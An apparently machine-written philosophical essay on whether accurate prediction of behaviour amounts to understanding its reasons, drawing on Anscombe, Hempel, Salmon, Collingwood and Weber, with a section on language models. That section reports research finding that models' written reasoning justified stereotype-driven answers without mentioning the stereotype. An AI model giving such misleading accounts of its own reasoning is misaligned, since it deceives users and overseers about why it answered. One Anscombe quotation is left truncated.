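# Does accurate prediction of behaviour amount to understanding the reasons for it?

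## Prediction, explanation and reasons

Any study of behaviour aims both to predict what someone will do and to understand why they do it, and philosophers, social scientists and artificial intelligence researchers disagree about how the two are related. The older dispute is about whether a historian or sociologist who can say when people will act in a certain way thereby knows their reasons for it. The newer one is about computer systems whose inner workings are opaque even to the engineers who build them. Both disputes depend a good deal on the meaning of words such as "reason", "why" and "prediction", each of which is used in more than one way.

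### The colleague who leaves at 5:10

Suppose a colleague leaves the office at 5:10 almost every day. An observer at the next desk predicts this each morning and is right 99% of the time. The colleague may be catching a bus, collecting a child from nursery, or avoiding someone whose shift ends at 5:15. The observer doesn't know which, and the predictions would be equally accurate in each case.

The observer has found a regularity, a pattern in what happens that a bystander can record without knowing what anyone means by it. A rule, by contrast, is a standard by which an act can be correct or incorrect, not just usual or unusual. If the firm requires staff to stay until five, nobody could complain about a departure at 5:25, though it would break the colleague's pattern. Leaving at 4:50 would break the rule, even if half the office did so every Friday.

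A cause helps to bring an event about, and a regularity alone does not show what the cause is. If a cleaner always arrives as a colleague leaves, her arrival may prompt him to leave, his leaving may be her signal to start, or both may go by the clock. *Final models* (2023), a paper on causes and purposes in statistics, cites the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's view that every correlation has one of these three structures.

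A prediction is a claim about a case whose outcome the predictor does not yet know. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) adopts the definition of an explanation as an answer to a why-question, which presupposes that the thing in question happened. Understanding is harder to define. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding* (2026), start from the common idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts fit together. They then distinguish accounts that define understanding by what a person or system can do from accounts that define it by what the person or system has inside, such as a working model of the thing understood.

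### Three senses of "reason"

"Why" can mean either "how come?" or "what for?", a distinction drawn by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Planets are round because of physics, and their roundness has no purpose. Ball bearings are round because their designers wanted them to roll. A story about habit or blood sugar would answer "how come?" about the departure at 5:10, but not "what for?".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) distinguishes three kinds of reason, a division that many philosophers of action now use. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an act, whether or not the agent acts on it. A motivating reason, or "the agent's reason", is the consideration in light of which the agent acted. An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why something happened, including facts the agent never considered.

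One fact can fill more than one of these roles. If a sugar tax will reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason for a finance minister to introduce it, and it may also be her motivating reason. But a corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, which is not a normative reason to introduce it.

The roles come apart most clearly when the agent is wrong. Say the colleague leaves for a 5:20 bus that the company withdrew last week without his noticing. That bus gives him no normative reason to go, because it does not exist. The consideration that moves him is still that a bus leaves at 5:20. What explains his going is a different fact, and a true one: he believes that a bus leaves at 5:20. The encyclopedia makes the point with Othello, who kills Desdemona because, as he thinks, she has been unfaithful. Her infidelity is what he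 acts on, his belief in it is what explains the killing, and she is innocent. (Some philosophers refuse to call a falsehood a reason at all and speak of an "apparent reason" in such cases.)

An agent can also have two reasons for an action and act on only one. The colleague may know that leaving at 5:10 lets him both catch the bus and avoid the man on the late shift, but leave only to catch the bus. A full list of the considerations he accepts would then not show which of them was his reason for leaving.

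### Anscombe's "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe tried to isolate the use of "why?" that asks for an agent's reason. She proposed that intentional actions are those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why ...", namely the sense in which a positive answer gives a reason for acting. She saw that this account could be circular, since it explains intentional action by reasons for acting. So she worked through the answers people give and separated those in which the speaker accepts the question from those in which the speaker rejects it.

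Anscombe's question "why?", which asks for a person's reasons for acting, does not apply if the person answers "I didn't know I was doing that" or shows that the movement was involuntary, like the jerk the body sometimes gives on the edge of sleep. Nor does it apply if the answer gives only evidence or only a cause. "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" is a true answer to a question "why?" about something a person did, but being startled was not a consideration in favour of knocking over the cup. The question does apply if the answer is "to catch the bus", which mentions something future, or "they attacked us first", which mentions a past harm as grounds for doing harm in return. It also applies if the answer is "for no particular reason", just as, in Anscombe's comparison, the question how much money she had in her pocket applies when the answer is "none".

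An observer might correctly predict that the colleague will leave at 5:10, even if the colleague packs up whenever the cleaner comes in and has never looked at the clock. Asked "why do you always leave at 5:10?", he could honestly answer "do I?". He leaves intentionally, but he does not intentionally leave at 5:10. In *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, Singh defends a reading on which reasons attach to an action only under the descriptions under which it is intentional. On this reading, a forecast can be right about the event but describe it in terms unrelated to the agent's reasons.

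Anscombe also distinguished a forecast from a statement of intention, though the two can use the same words. If the colleague says "I'll be gone by a quarter past" and someone asks him why, he might answer "I always am", which is evidence that he will go, or "The nursery shuts at half past", which is a reason for going. Anscombe called both kinds of statement "predictions" and told them apart by the justification the speaker would offer.

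Anscombe's best-known illustration is a man who goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may match, but if both say "butter" and the man has bought margarine, the detective's record is wrong, whereas the man's mistake is in what he did and not in his list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* takes the passage to contrast two ways of knowing what happens, by observing it and by intentionally doing it. The observer at the next desk is in the detective's position, however accurate the record.

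Anscombe denied that reasons of this kind are causes. Most later philosophers have sided with Donald Davidson, who held that an agent's reason explains an action by causing it.

### Held-out prediction and prediction under intervention

"The observer can predict when he leaves" can refer to two different abilities. One is held-out prediction, which means predicting cases that the observer did not use to build the forecast but that come from the same kind of situation. For example, the observer might keep a record from January to June and then forecast July to December. Machine-learning researchers test their systems this way when they fit a system to training data and score it on separate test data.

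Suppose the observer persuades the bus company to run the 5:20 bus at 5:40 for a week. This is an intervention, a deliberate change to one factor to see whether the behaviour changes with it. The philosopher James Woodward has built an account of explanation around such changes. Once the colleague hears of the new time, he will probably start leaving later if he leaves to catch the bus, but not if he leaves to walk to the nursery. The hypotheses about his reason now give different forecasts, although they gave the same one for every ordinary day. A single intervention may still not identify his reason, since he might take the bus to the nursery.

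An observer can score highly on held-out data while getting these cases wrong, because they are rare. If the buses are on strike for two of the 230 working days in a year, an observer who predicts every ordinary day correctly and both strike days incorrectly scores 228 out of 230, or just over 99%, even though the strike days bear most directly on whether the man leaves to catch the bus.

Social scientists have run into the same ambiguity. Hofman, Watts and colleagues, in *Integrating explanation and prediction in computational social science* (2021), sort research by whether it aims at explanation or prediction, and by whether it only observes or also deals with interventions. In the summary by Watts's Computational Social Science Lab, one kind of work describes what has happened, another estimates the effect of changing a situation, and a third forecasts outcomes in similar situations.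 The fourth kind, which the lab calls rare, tries to use causal relationships to predict outcomes nobody has yet seen. According to *The Integration of Explanation and Prediction in Behavioral Science* (2026), when the two traditions are kept apart, explanatory studies show that a factor has some effect but not how much, while predictive models capture how factors combine but may pick up patterns that fail when conditions change.

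Such failures can be abrupt. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, cites an experiment in which Gary Marcus trained a small network, using only even numbers, to return whatever number it received. It did well on nearby even numbers but gave nonsensical answers for odd ones. The change of inputs was enough to cause the failure, without any intervention. Success on held-out data is weak evidence of success on unfamiliar cases, whether an experimenter produces them or they arise on their own.

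### Four claims

Writers on prediction and understanding often slide between four claims:

1. Prediction suffices for understanding reasons. Anyone who can forecast an agent's behaviour well enough knows why the agent behaves that way.
2. Understanding requires the ability to predict. Someone who grasps an agent's reasons must be able to forecast at least some of what the agent will do.
3. Prediction is evidence of understanding. Success makes it more likely that the predictor has grasped the reasons, without guaranteeing it.
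4. Having reasons consists in being predictable in a certain way. There is no further fact about an agent's reasons for a forecaster to miss.

On Carl Hempel's covering-law model, to explain an event is to derive it from laws and particular facts, which makes explanation very close to prediction. But a person can hold that prediction is necessary for understanding and not sufficient. Freeborn takes this view of understanding in general and illustrates it with the planets. Tycho Brahe could forecast their positions over short periods by interpolating between his observations. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and Isaac Newton could derive the ellipse from a law of gravitation. On Freeborn's account, all three could predict, and each understood more than the one before. Planets have no reasons, so the example concerns understanding why something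 happens and leaves open whether grasping an agent's reason is the same kind of achievement.

Chen and colleagues use an invented case to distinguish understanding from evidence of it. One program, LOOK-UP, stores measured distances for falling objects and gets 83% of a test right. Another, EQUATION, calculates distances from Newton's laws, ignoring air resistance, and gets 76%. A scientist who thinks that test performance constitutes understanding will say that LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. A scientist who treats performance as indirect evidence can prefer EQUATION, because its formula captures how distance depends on time. Both scientists accept the same test results, and they might also agree that some results are weak evidence, since, as Chen and colleagues note, a measure becomes a poor guide once someone has optimised a system to do well on it.

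The claim that having reasons consists in being predictable in a certain way is about the agent, whereas the other three claims are about the person trying to understand the agent. Dennett is its best-known defender. The claim depends heavily on what "in a certain way" means. The observer predicts that the colleague will leave at 5:10 from how often the colleague has done so on past days. Someone who accepts the claim can still say that this is the wrong way to predict, and that the kind of prediction that matters is based on what the colleague wants and believes.

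### What a language model's reasons could be

A language model is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or part of a word) is. A program selects a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model therefore predicts text, which is separate from whether an observer can predict the model.

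Someone who asks for a language model's internal reasons for an answer may want the considerations the model states. Models readily produce these, either when a user asks or in a "chain of thought", which is step-by-step reasoning written before the answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) observes that people who ask "why did you say that?" are usually asking for considerations that, if true, would make the answer make sense. A reply of this kind may give a good normative reason for the answer without establishing what led the model to it.

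People who ask why a model gave an answer may want to know which inputs would change the answer if they were different. The model's stated reasons can leave these inputs out. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises work by Turpin and colleagues, who tested models on questions designed to reveal social bias. They found that the models' written reasoning often justified answers driven by stereotypes without mentioning the stereotyped feature.

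Or they may want to know which computation produced the output. Knowing which inputs matter is not enough to identify it either, because different computations can respond to the same inputs in the same way. LOOK-UP and EQUATION can return the same distance for every time in the table, though LOOK-UP retrieves a stored number and EQUATION calculates it.

A model's explanation of its own answer may help an observer predict its other answers without accurately describing how it produced that one. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) holds that language models have no access to the internal processes that generate their outputs. Both could be right, since a model might not need such access to give an explanation that improves an observer's predictions.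 People may call a pattern in the model's outputs, the process that generates them, or the model's explanation a "reason", but that does not make it a motivating reason. A motivating reason is something in light of which an agent acts, and whether language models act in this way is disputed.

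## Explaining by laws: Hempel's covering-law model

If Carl Hempel's covering-law model is right, someone who can predict behaviour from laws has little left to learn about why it happens. In 1948 Hempel came close to saying that any good prediction is also an explanation, a view writers often credit to him, but in 1965 he called it an open question.

### Deduction from laws

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, start with a thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury dips briefly before it rises. The heat reaches the glass first, so the tube expands and the mercury has more room. Then the mercury warms up too, and its level rises because it expands more than glass does. This explanation combines particular facts (the thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury, and it is now in hot water) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand and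 how slowly glass conducts heat. Together, these facts and laws entail that the mercury will first fall and then rise.

The general pattern is the deductive-nomological schema, or D-N schema, from the Greek *nomos*, "law":

```
C1, C2, ..., Ck    particular facts
L1, L2, ..., Lr    general laws
-----------------------------------
E                  the event
```

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for an explanation. The statement being explained must follow logically from the premises, and the premises must include laws that the deduction needs, be testable in principle, and be true. They required the premises to be true, not just strongly supported by evidence, because otherwise an explanation could be correct one year and incorrect the next, when new evidence came in.

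The laws can be mathematical. The period *t* of a simple pendulum follows the law *t* = 2π√(*l*/*g*), where *l* is its length and *g* is the acceleration of free fall. If the pendulum is 100 centimetres long and *g* is about 9.8 metres per second squared, it follows that a full swing takes about two seconds.

A law in this sense is more than a regularity. Hempel, in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), compares the law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure with the statement that all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Both may be true, but the gas law also supports the claim that the oxygen in a particular cylinder would have expanded if someone had heated it, while the statement about the board gives no reason to think that Robert Crocker would have been bald if he had joined. Hempel admitted that he had no fully satisfactory definition of a law.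 The difference still matters for the observer who has recorded a colleague leaving at 5:10 every day, because the observer can't work out from the record alone when the colleague would leave if the buses changed.

Hempel used an example from Galileo to illustrate what laws add. Gunners already knew that a cannon fires farthest when raised to 45 degrees. A character in Galileo's dialogue says that understanding why this happens far outweighs hearing it from others or even seeing it in repeated trials. Galileo deduced the gunners' result from his laws of motion. He also deduced that shots aimed equally far above and below 45 degrees have equal ranges, which perhaps nobody had observed.

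### Statistical laws

Many explanations use laws that hold only most of the time. Hempel's main example is John Jones, who recovers from a streptococcal infection after taking penicillin. Penicillin doesn't cure every such infection, so nobody can deduce that Jones will recover. Hempel's inductive-statistical schema, or I-S schema, replaces the deduction with strong support:

```
The probability of recovery, given a streptococcal
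infection and penicillin, is close to 1
Jones had a streptococcal infection and took penicillin
=================================== [makes very likely]
Jones recovered
```

The double line means that the premises make the conclusion likely without entailing it. Two such arguments can therefore have true premises and contradictory conclusions, which is impossible for two sound deductions. For example, some strains of streptococcus resist penicillin. If Jones has one of them, a second argument with true premises makes it very likely that he will *not* recover.

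Hempel's remedy was a "requirement of maximal specificity". Roughly, if people know that Jones belongs to a narrower class with a different probability of recovery, they must use that class's probability. Classes defined by the outcome do not count, because they would make every recovery certain. Whether a statistical argument explains an event therefore depends on what people know at the time. A rational forecaster must meet the same requirement, and Hempel concluded that an acceptable statistical explanation is also an acceptable potential prediction, given the same body of knowledge.

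The "covering-law model" includes both schemas. The historian's philosopher William Dray, one of its main critics, coined the name.

### History and the cotton market

Hempel had already applied the idea to human affairs in "The Function of General Laws in History" (1942). He argued that historians rely on general laws when they explain events, usually without stating them. This contradicted the common opinion that historians, unlike physicists, describe particular events and have no use for general laws. If a historian says that farmers left the Dust Bowl for California because drought had made their lives precarious and California seemed to offer better conditions, the explanation assumes something like a law that populations tend to move where conditions are better. Hempel called such incomplete accounts "explanation sketches", which further research would have to fill in. He denied that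 imagining oneself in a historical figure's place could replace the missing laws.

*Hempel after 70 years* (2012) blames the article for "several fruitless decades of debate". Wesley Salmon, in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, also treats the article as the start of the dispute over whether historical explanations must appeal to laws.

Hempel and Oppenheim gave the example of cotton prices in the autumn of 1946, which fell so sharply that exchanges in New York, New Orleans and Chicago suspended trading. Newspapers traced the fall to a large speculator in New Orleans who began to sell because he feared his holdings were too big, after which smaller speculators panicked and copied him. On the covering-law reading, this explanation assumes the law of supply and demand and regularities in how people act when trying to protect their money. Hempel and Oppenheim conceded that the explanation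 was incomplete because nobody could yet state those regularities precisely.

The philosopher Michael Scriven thought the covering-law model got ordinary explanation wrong. In his view, as Salmon reports it, "the car stood outside overnight without antifreeze, and it froze" fully explains a burst radiator. The law that water expands on freezing can justify the explanation if someone doubts it, but the explanation is complete without it. Hempel agreed that a mechanic or a physician may be very good at identifying causes without being able to cite a law. He argued that their judgements still imply that laws exist, because we check whether a treatment caused an improvement by looking for similar results in similar cases. That is a reasonable point about evidence, but it also means that a person can know why something happened well before anyone can write down the argument in the form Hempel's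 model requires.

### What Hempel claimed about symmetry

The symmetry thesis combines two claims:

- Every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction.
- Every adequate prediction could have served as an explanation.

Hempel and Oppenheim stated the first claim directly when they wrote that an explanation is not fully adequate unless its premises "could have served as a basis for predicting the phenomenon under consideration". They stated the second less directly, saying that the same formal analysis applies to scientific prediction and that explanation and prediction differ only pragmatically. Supplying the laws and facts after the event has happened is explanation, while deriving the event from them beforehand is prediction. Hempel's *Deductive Nomological vs. Statistical Explanation* (1962) again described both as deducing "whatever is being explained or predicted" from laws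 and facts.

By 1965 Hempel was treating the two claims differently. He called the claim that explanations could have served as predictions "sound". For D-N explanations it is almost trivial, because the premises entail the event, so anyone who had known them in time could have predicted it. He also proposed the general principle that any rationally acceptable answer to "why did this happen?" must show that the event was to be expected, at least with reasonable probability.

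Hempel then said that the converse of this principle fails. Measurements can give excellent grounds for believing that the earth's magnetic field varies over the day without explaining why it does. He thought this was because explanations, unlike predictions, require general laws.

Hempel was more hesitant at the end of the same discussion. A long record of coin tosses is a good basis for predicting the proportion of heads in the next long series, but the old tosses do not explain the new ones. Salmon gives a similar example, in which someone who has tried many tasteless figs from one tree warns a friend that the next will be tasteless too. On Rudolf Carnap's theory of probability, such inferences go from observed cases to new ones on logical grounds, without a law. On some other theories, the forecaster must assume that the cases come from a random process with stable probabilities. That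 assumption is a statistical law, so the prediction would be an incompletely stated explanation. Because the dispute over probability was unsettled, Hempel wrote that he would treat the claim about predictions as "an open question".

### Predictions that do not explain

Even predictions that use laws can fail to explain. In Salmon's example, a storm follows whenever the reading on a working barometer drops sharply. From that law and a sharp drop this morning, a forecaster can deduce that a storm is coming. The deduction fits the D-N schema, but the drop in the reading doesn't explain the storm. Falling air pressure causes both, and the deduction leaves it out.

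Later causal accounts of explanation build on two features of the case. First, once a forecaster knows what the air pressure has done, the barometer reading doesn't change the probability of a storm, so the barometer is useful only because it tracks the pressure. Second, pushing the needle down by hand would not cause a storm. Woodward's account of explanation, which focuses on interventions, relies on this second feature.

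Hempel discussed a medical example of the same problem. Koplik spots are small whitish spots inside the cheeks that appear early in measles. If the later symptoms always follow them, a doctor who sees the spots can deduce that a fever is coming. But the spots don't explain the fever, because the virus causes both.

Hempel did not think this was decisive. He suggested that people may hesitate to call the spots explanatory because they doubt that the connection is a universal law. A small local injection of the virus might produce the spots without the full disease, and then the generalisation would be reliable in practice but not a law. But testing this would require an intervention, producing the spots by a different route and checking whether the fever follows, so the reply relies on causal knowledge that the schema leaves out. Hempel also accepted statistical laws elsewhere. If measles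 follows the spots in nearly every case, the argument from spots to fever seems to fit his I-S schema despite rare exceptions.

Other examples involve no common cause. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a flagpole ten metres high casts a shadow ten metres long. One can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, the sun's angle and the fact that light travels in straight lines. One can equally well deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger used this example to show that a D-N argument can run in the wrong direction, from effect to cause, because the geometry is the same both ways even though only the pole causes the shadow.

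Hempel knew of the problem from the pendulum, whose length one can calculate from its period. He questioned the idea that length explains period because people can change the period by changing the length. His objection was that people can also change the period "at will", by changing the length. But a motionless pendulum has a length and no period, as Bromberger's analysis implies. Changing the length of a swinging pendulum also changes its period, whereas holding a magnet under an iron bob shortens the period without changing the length. Woodward's account uses that asymmetry to determine which quantity explains the other.

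Bas van Fraassen later described a case in which a shadow does help to explain a height. A man builds a tower exactly tall enough for its shadow to reach a certain terrace at sunset. The explanation depends on the builder's wish for that shadow. The wish, unlike the shadow, came before the tower and helped to cause it.

A D-N argument can also include a factor that makes no difference. In another stock example that Salmon collects, a man has taken his wife's birth-control pills and has not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the conclusion follows from true premises, but the pills are irrelevant because he would not have become pregnant without them. Salmon concludes from Bromberger's work that an explanation must cite something that makes a difference to whether the event occurs.

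In *Foresight and Understanding* (1961), Stephen Toulmin gave the example of the Babylonians, who could forecast eclipses without a theory of what an eclipse is. According to Jones's *The Adaptation of Babylonian Methods in Greek Numerical Astronomy*, the Babylonians of the last five centuries BC combined arithmetical sequences to predict the apparent motions of the heavenly bodies, while Greek astronomy was traditionally geometrical. One simple numerical pattern is that eclipses tend to recur after 223 lunar months, or a little over 18 years. Someone can use it to predict a lunar eclipse without knowing that the moon goes dark because it passes through the earth's shadow.

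The Babylonian forecasts lacked a mechanism. An astronomer who knows how the sun, earth and moon move can explain why the interval is 223 months, and why the moon is never eclipsed when it is half full. In Salmon's view, sailors before Newton were in a similar position, since they could predict the tides from the moon but did not know what connected the two. Salmon later argued that to explain an event is to trace the causal processes and interactions that produce it. Hempel could answer that the Babylonians and the sailors had only narrow generalisations, and that deriving these from Newton's laws is the kind of explanation he recommended. But the barometer case shows that deducing an event from a law is not enough to explain it, so the derivation from Newton's laws must be valuable partly because those laws describe causes.

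### Explanations that do not predict

Scriven attacked the other claim, that every explanation could have served as a prediction. Paresis is a disease that develops only in people with untreated syphilis, so it seems correct to explain a patient's paresis by his earlier syphilis. But according to Salmon, only about a quarter of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, so anyone who knew only about the syphilis should have predicted that the patient would not get it.

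Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain paresis because so few people with syphilis develop it. Likewise, buying a ticket for the Irish sweepstakes doesn't explain why a particular man won, even though only people who buy tickets can win. He suggested a fuller account of a similar case, skin cancer after strong ultraviolet radiation. Only some people are sensitive to radiation. The cancer is evidence that the patient was sensitive, and sensitivity together with exposure explains the cancer. A doctor who could test for sensitivity in advance could have predicted the cancer.

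Salmon nevertheless thinks that the paresis case succeeds against Hempel's view of statistical explanation, though not against D-N explanation, where the premises entail the event. Syphilis raises the chance of paresis from zero to about 25%, a large increase, though paresis remains unlikely. Salmon's own statistical-relevance model drops Hempel's demand for high probability. In this model, a factor can help to explain an event by changing its probability, whether or not the event was likely.

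Another of Scriven's examples is about a reason for acting, or something close to one. A man kills his unfaithful wife out of intense jealousy. His friends might have known beforehand that he was jealous, but they could learn that he was jealous *enough* to kill her only from the killing. Hempel replied that they could have predicted the killing if they had known how intense the jealousy was, and that he had claimed no more than this. He called an explanation "self-evidencing" when the event it explains is an indispensable part of the evidence for one of its premises, and noted that such explanations need not be circular. For example, astronomers infer that a star contains hydrogen from the dark lines in its spectrum, and then explain the lines by the hydrogen.

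The reply works, but it weakens the link between understanding and prediction. Astronomers have independent evidence about how hydrogen absorbs light, but "jealous enough to kill" may mean little more than "so jealous that he killed". That premise would guarantee the prediction because it already contains the outcome. Understanding requires the ability to predict here, if at all, only in the sense that someone with better information could have predicted the killing. People who correctly understand afterwards why the man did it may have had no way to predict it.

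### Forecasting what people do

Suppose the colleague who leaves at 5:10 always puts on his coat two minutes before he goes. The coat predicts his leaving very well, even on days when he goes early. It is like the barometer, because his decision to go leads him both to put on the coat and to leave, and hiding the coat would probably not keep him in the office. An observer who relied on the coat could predict his leaving correctly every day and still have no idea why he goes.

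The observer's record of past departures could come close to satisfying the I-S schema. If the colleague has a stable 99% probability of leaving at 5:10 on a working day, and today is a working day, he will very likely leave at 5:10 today. If that generalisation counts as a statistical law, it explains his departure under the schema. But the explanation is only that he nearly always leaves then, which gives none of the considerations he acted on.

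An observer could instead use laws about motives, such as that people who want to catch a bus usually leave in time for it. These laws mention what the colleague wants, but they often predict less precisely than the record does. A friend who knows about the 5:20 bus can predict that the colleague will leave in time to catch it, while an observer using the record can predict the minute without knowing about the bus. Hempel makes a related point about Freud, who once wrote "Thursday, October 20th" on a note in September and traced the slip to his wish that a patient due on 20 October were already there. Even if there were a law that slips express strong wishes, it would imply only that Freud would make some slip expressing that wish, not this particular one. Hempel calls this a "partial explanation".

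Laws about motives also may not identify the motive someone acted on. Hempel describes a copper rod that is heated and stretched at the same time. One can deduce that it gets longer from the law about heat or from the law about stress, and he accepts each deduction as an explanation of the bare fact that it lengthened. Both factors contributed to the rod's lengthening, but the colleague with two motives for leaving, the bus and the man on the late shift, may act on only one. Two arguments from his motives would then have true premises and the right conclusion, though one would cite a consideration that played no part in his leaving. Hempel's schema for explanation by reasons adds a premise that the agent is rational, but an observer can't use that premise to work out which motive the colleague acted on.

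How far the examples from physics and medicine apply to people depends on what reasons are. If an agent's reason is a cause of the action, as Davidson held, the examples apply directly, because a forecast can succeed by tracking a symptom of the cause. If Anscombe was right that reasons are not causes, an observer could identify every cause of the colleague's departure without identifying the colleague's reason for leaving. On either view, accurate prediction alone is not enough for understanding. The examples are weaker against Dennett's position, because he can agree that coats and barometers are the wrong basis for a prediction and still hold that beliefs and desires are the right one.

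## Understanding from the agent's point of view: the verstehen tradition

Hempel held that explaining why a man leaves his office, like explaining why a radiator bursts, requires laws and particular facts. Since the nineteenth century, mostly German historians, philosophers and sociologists had argued that studying people requires a different kind of inquiry from studying physical objects, because people's actions mean something to them. They called the grasp of this meaning *Verstehen*, the German word for understanding. They disagreed about how to achieve it and about whether an interpretation that makes sense of an action still needs checking against how people usually behave.

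### Droysen and Dilthey

The Prussian historian Johann Gustav Droysen (1808–1884) held that the physical sciences aim to explain and that history aims to understand. He thought historians could understand people in the past because they share a nature with them. People express their inner lives in forms that others can see or hear, and the expression calls up a similar inner process in whoever perceives it. Someone who hears a cry of anguish, for instance, has some sense of the anguish. Historians can't hear the dead, so they work back from what the dead left behind, such as letters, laws and buildings.

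The philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey (1833–1911) made the contrast famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wilhelm Dilthey* (2008) quotes his 1894 claim that we explain by intellect alone but understand by using all the powers of the mind together. At that stage he stressed how directly people know their own experience. In *The Rise of Hermeneutics*, Dilthey (1900) gave more weight to external evidence. He argued that we first meet other people only as gestures, sounds and actions, and he defined understanding as recognising the mental life that these signs express. Observers have to fill in that mental life from their own sense of what living is like. On this definition, we can understand nature only in a metaphorical sense.

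Some critics have read Dilthey's account of understanding as a naive theory of empathy, in which scholars simply transport themselves into other people's minds. Harrington's *Dilthey, Empathy and Verstehen* rejects that reading and finds in Dilthey a sophisticated defence of the role of feeling in understanding. Dilthey's late work also gives shared customs a large role. If a man picks up a hammer near some nails and boards, an observer can reasonably assume that he means to build something. The observer needs to know what people use hammers for, but does not need to share the man's feelings. The interpreter has to look for a wider context only when the usual meaning does not fit, for example because a writer's statements seem inconsistent, and Dilthey thought the author's psychology should be the last context to consider.

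Dilthey admitted that historians can always be wrong about why people acted, and that the people themselves can spread false accounts of their motives. He exempted the works of great poets and philosophers, which he thought could only be true expressions of their makers' inner lives. Even if he was right about them, the exemption does not cover ordinary actions such as leaving the office at 5:10.

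### Collingwood's re-enactment

The Oxford philosopher and archaeologist R. G. Collingwood gave a more intellectual account, concerned with thoughts rather than feelings. In *The Idea of History*, he distinguishes the outside of an event from its inside. When Caesar crossed the Rubicon, the outside was the movement of some men across a river on a certain date, and the inside was his defiance of Republican law. An action has both, and the historian has to find the thought inside it.

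Collingwood argued that a historian can discover the thought behind an action only by thinking it again. To learn why Caesar acted, the historian must picture the situation as Caesar faced it and work through the possible ways of dealing with it. Collingwood called this the re-enactment of past thought. The historian brings his or her own knowledge to the problem and judges Caesar's reasoning while following it, so re-enactment is not passive immersion in another mind.

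"Why?" therefore means different things in science and in history. A chemist who asks why a piece of litmus paper turned pink wants to know on what kinds of occasion litmus paper turns pink. A historian who asks why Brutus stabbed Caesar wants to know what thought made Brutus decide to do it. Once the historian has found that thought, he doesn't need to search further for causes or laws. Collingwood wrote, "When he knows what happened, he already knows why it happened." If we already understand how Napoleon rose to power, learning that similar things have happened elsewhere adds nothing to that understanding.

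Historians still have to discover the reasons, because "what happened" here includes the thought. The observer at the next desk knows the outside of the colleague's departure to the minute, but not the thought behind it, and so has not yet discovered what happened in Collingwood's sense. The difficulty is establishing which thought it was. Two historians could each think their way through a different and sensible plan of Caesar's, and they cannot tell by re-enactment which plan was his. For that they need documents and other evidence about Caesar.

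Collingwood also separated understanding from prediction. The historian, he said, "has no gift of prophecy". Feudal barons behaved in fairly constant ways while feudal society lasted, but nobody could safely project those patterns beyond it. If he was right, someone can completely understand an agent's reasons without being able to predict what people will think or do next.

### Weber's two requirements

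Max Weber (1864–1920), one of the founders of sociology, combined the study of meaning with the study of regularity. He defined sociology in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* as a science that interprets social action to explain its course and effects causally. He thought imaginative sympathy helped greatly with understanding but was not necessary for it, and repeated the saying that one need not have been Caesar to understand Caesar.

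Weber separated two kinds of understanding that Dilthey's hammer example conflates. We understand by direct observation that a man with an axe is chopping wood, but we need explanatory understanding to grasp his motive. The chopping could look the same whether he is doing it to earn a wage, stock up on firewood, get some exercise or work off a fit of rage.

Weber insisted that an interpretation of a motive, however clear, is only a plausible hypothesis about the cause of an action. People may conceal their real motives even from themselves. Actions that look alike may have very different, sometimes opposite, motives. People also often feel conflicting impulses, all of them understandable, and nobody can judge the relative strength of those impulses until the person acts.

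Weber therefore set two requirements for an interpretation. It has *adequacy on the level of meaning* if the parts of the conduct, taken in relation to one another, form a "typical" complex of meaning "according to our habitual modes of thought and feeling". It has *causal adequacy* if, according to established generalisations from experience, there is a probability that the sequence "will always actually occur in the same way". He illustrated the difference with a sum. The correct solution is adequate on the level of meaning, by our current norms of calculation. A causally adequate account gives the probability that people will get the sum right or wrong, so it must allow for typical mistakes.

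Gresham's law illustrates both requirements. Suppose shopkeepers must by law accept a worn silver coin and a full-weight one at the same value. A customer who has both, and wants to lose as little as possible, will pay with the worn coin and keep the heavy one. If most people do this, the heavy coins disappear from circulation. The reasoning is easy to follow, so the interpretation is adequate on the level of meaning. Checking whether people really behave this way requires statistics on which coins disappeared, and Weber judged that these supported the interpretation very well.

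Without the statistics, we would have a good argument about what a careful customer would do but no evidence that actual customers did it. Weber said that such a law, however well demonstrated in theory, would be worthless for understanding action in the real world. If we had only the statistics, we would know that heavy coins vanish but not why. People knew that the coins vanished before anyone formulated the law, and Weber thought their need for a causal understanding would have remained unsatisfied without the interpretation. He wrote that behaviour we can't interpret remains an "incomprehensible statistical probability", however uniform it is and however exactly we measure it.

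The observer's record of departures at 5:10 gives a probability of this sort. A wish to catch the 5:20 bus would make the departures comprehensible and fit what people usually do, but so would the colleague's other possible motives. Weber's requirements rule out interpretations that make no sense or that people's behaviour does not bear out, but several interpretations can meet both requirements.

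Weber's remedy was to compare cases that are alike except for the motive in question. A bus strike would provide such a comparison for the colleague. Weber discussed the historian Eduard Meyer's theory that the Greek victories over Persia at Marathon, Salamis and Plataea shaped the later culture of the West. Historians can't observe what would have followed a Persian victory in Greece, but they can look at how the Persians behaved where they did win, in Jerusalem, Egypt and Asia Minor. Where no comparison is possible, they can only imagine the motive away and work out what would probably have followed, a procedure Weber called dangerous and uncertain.

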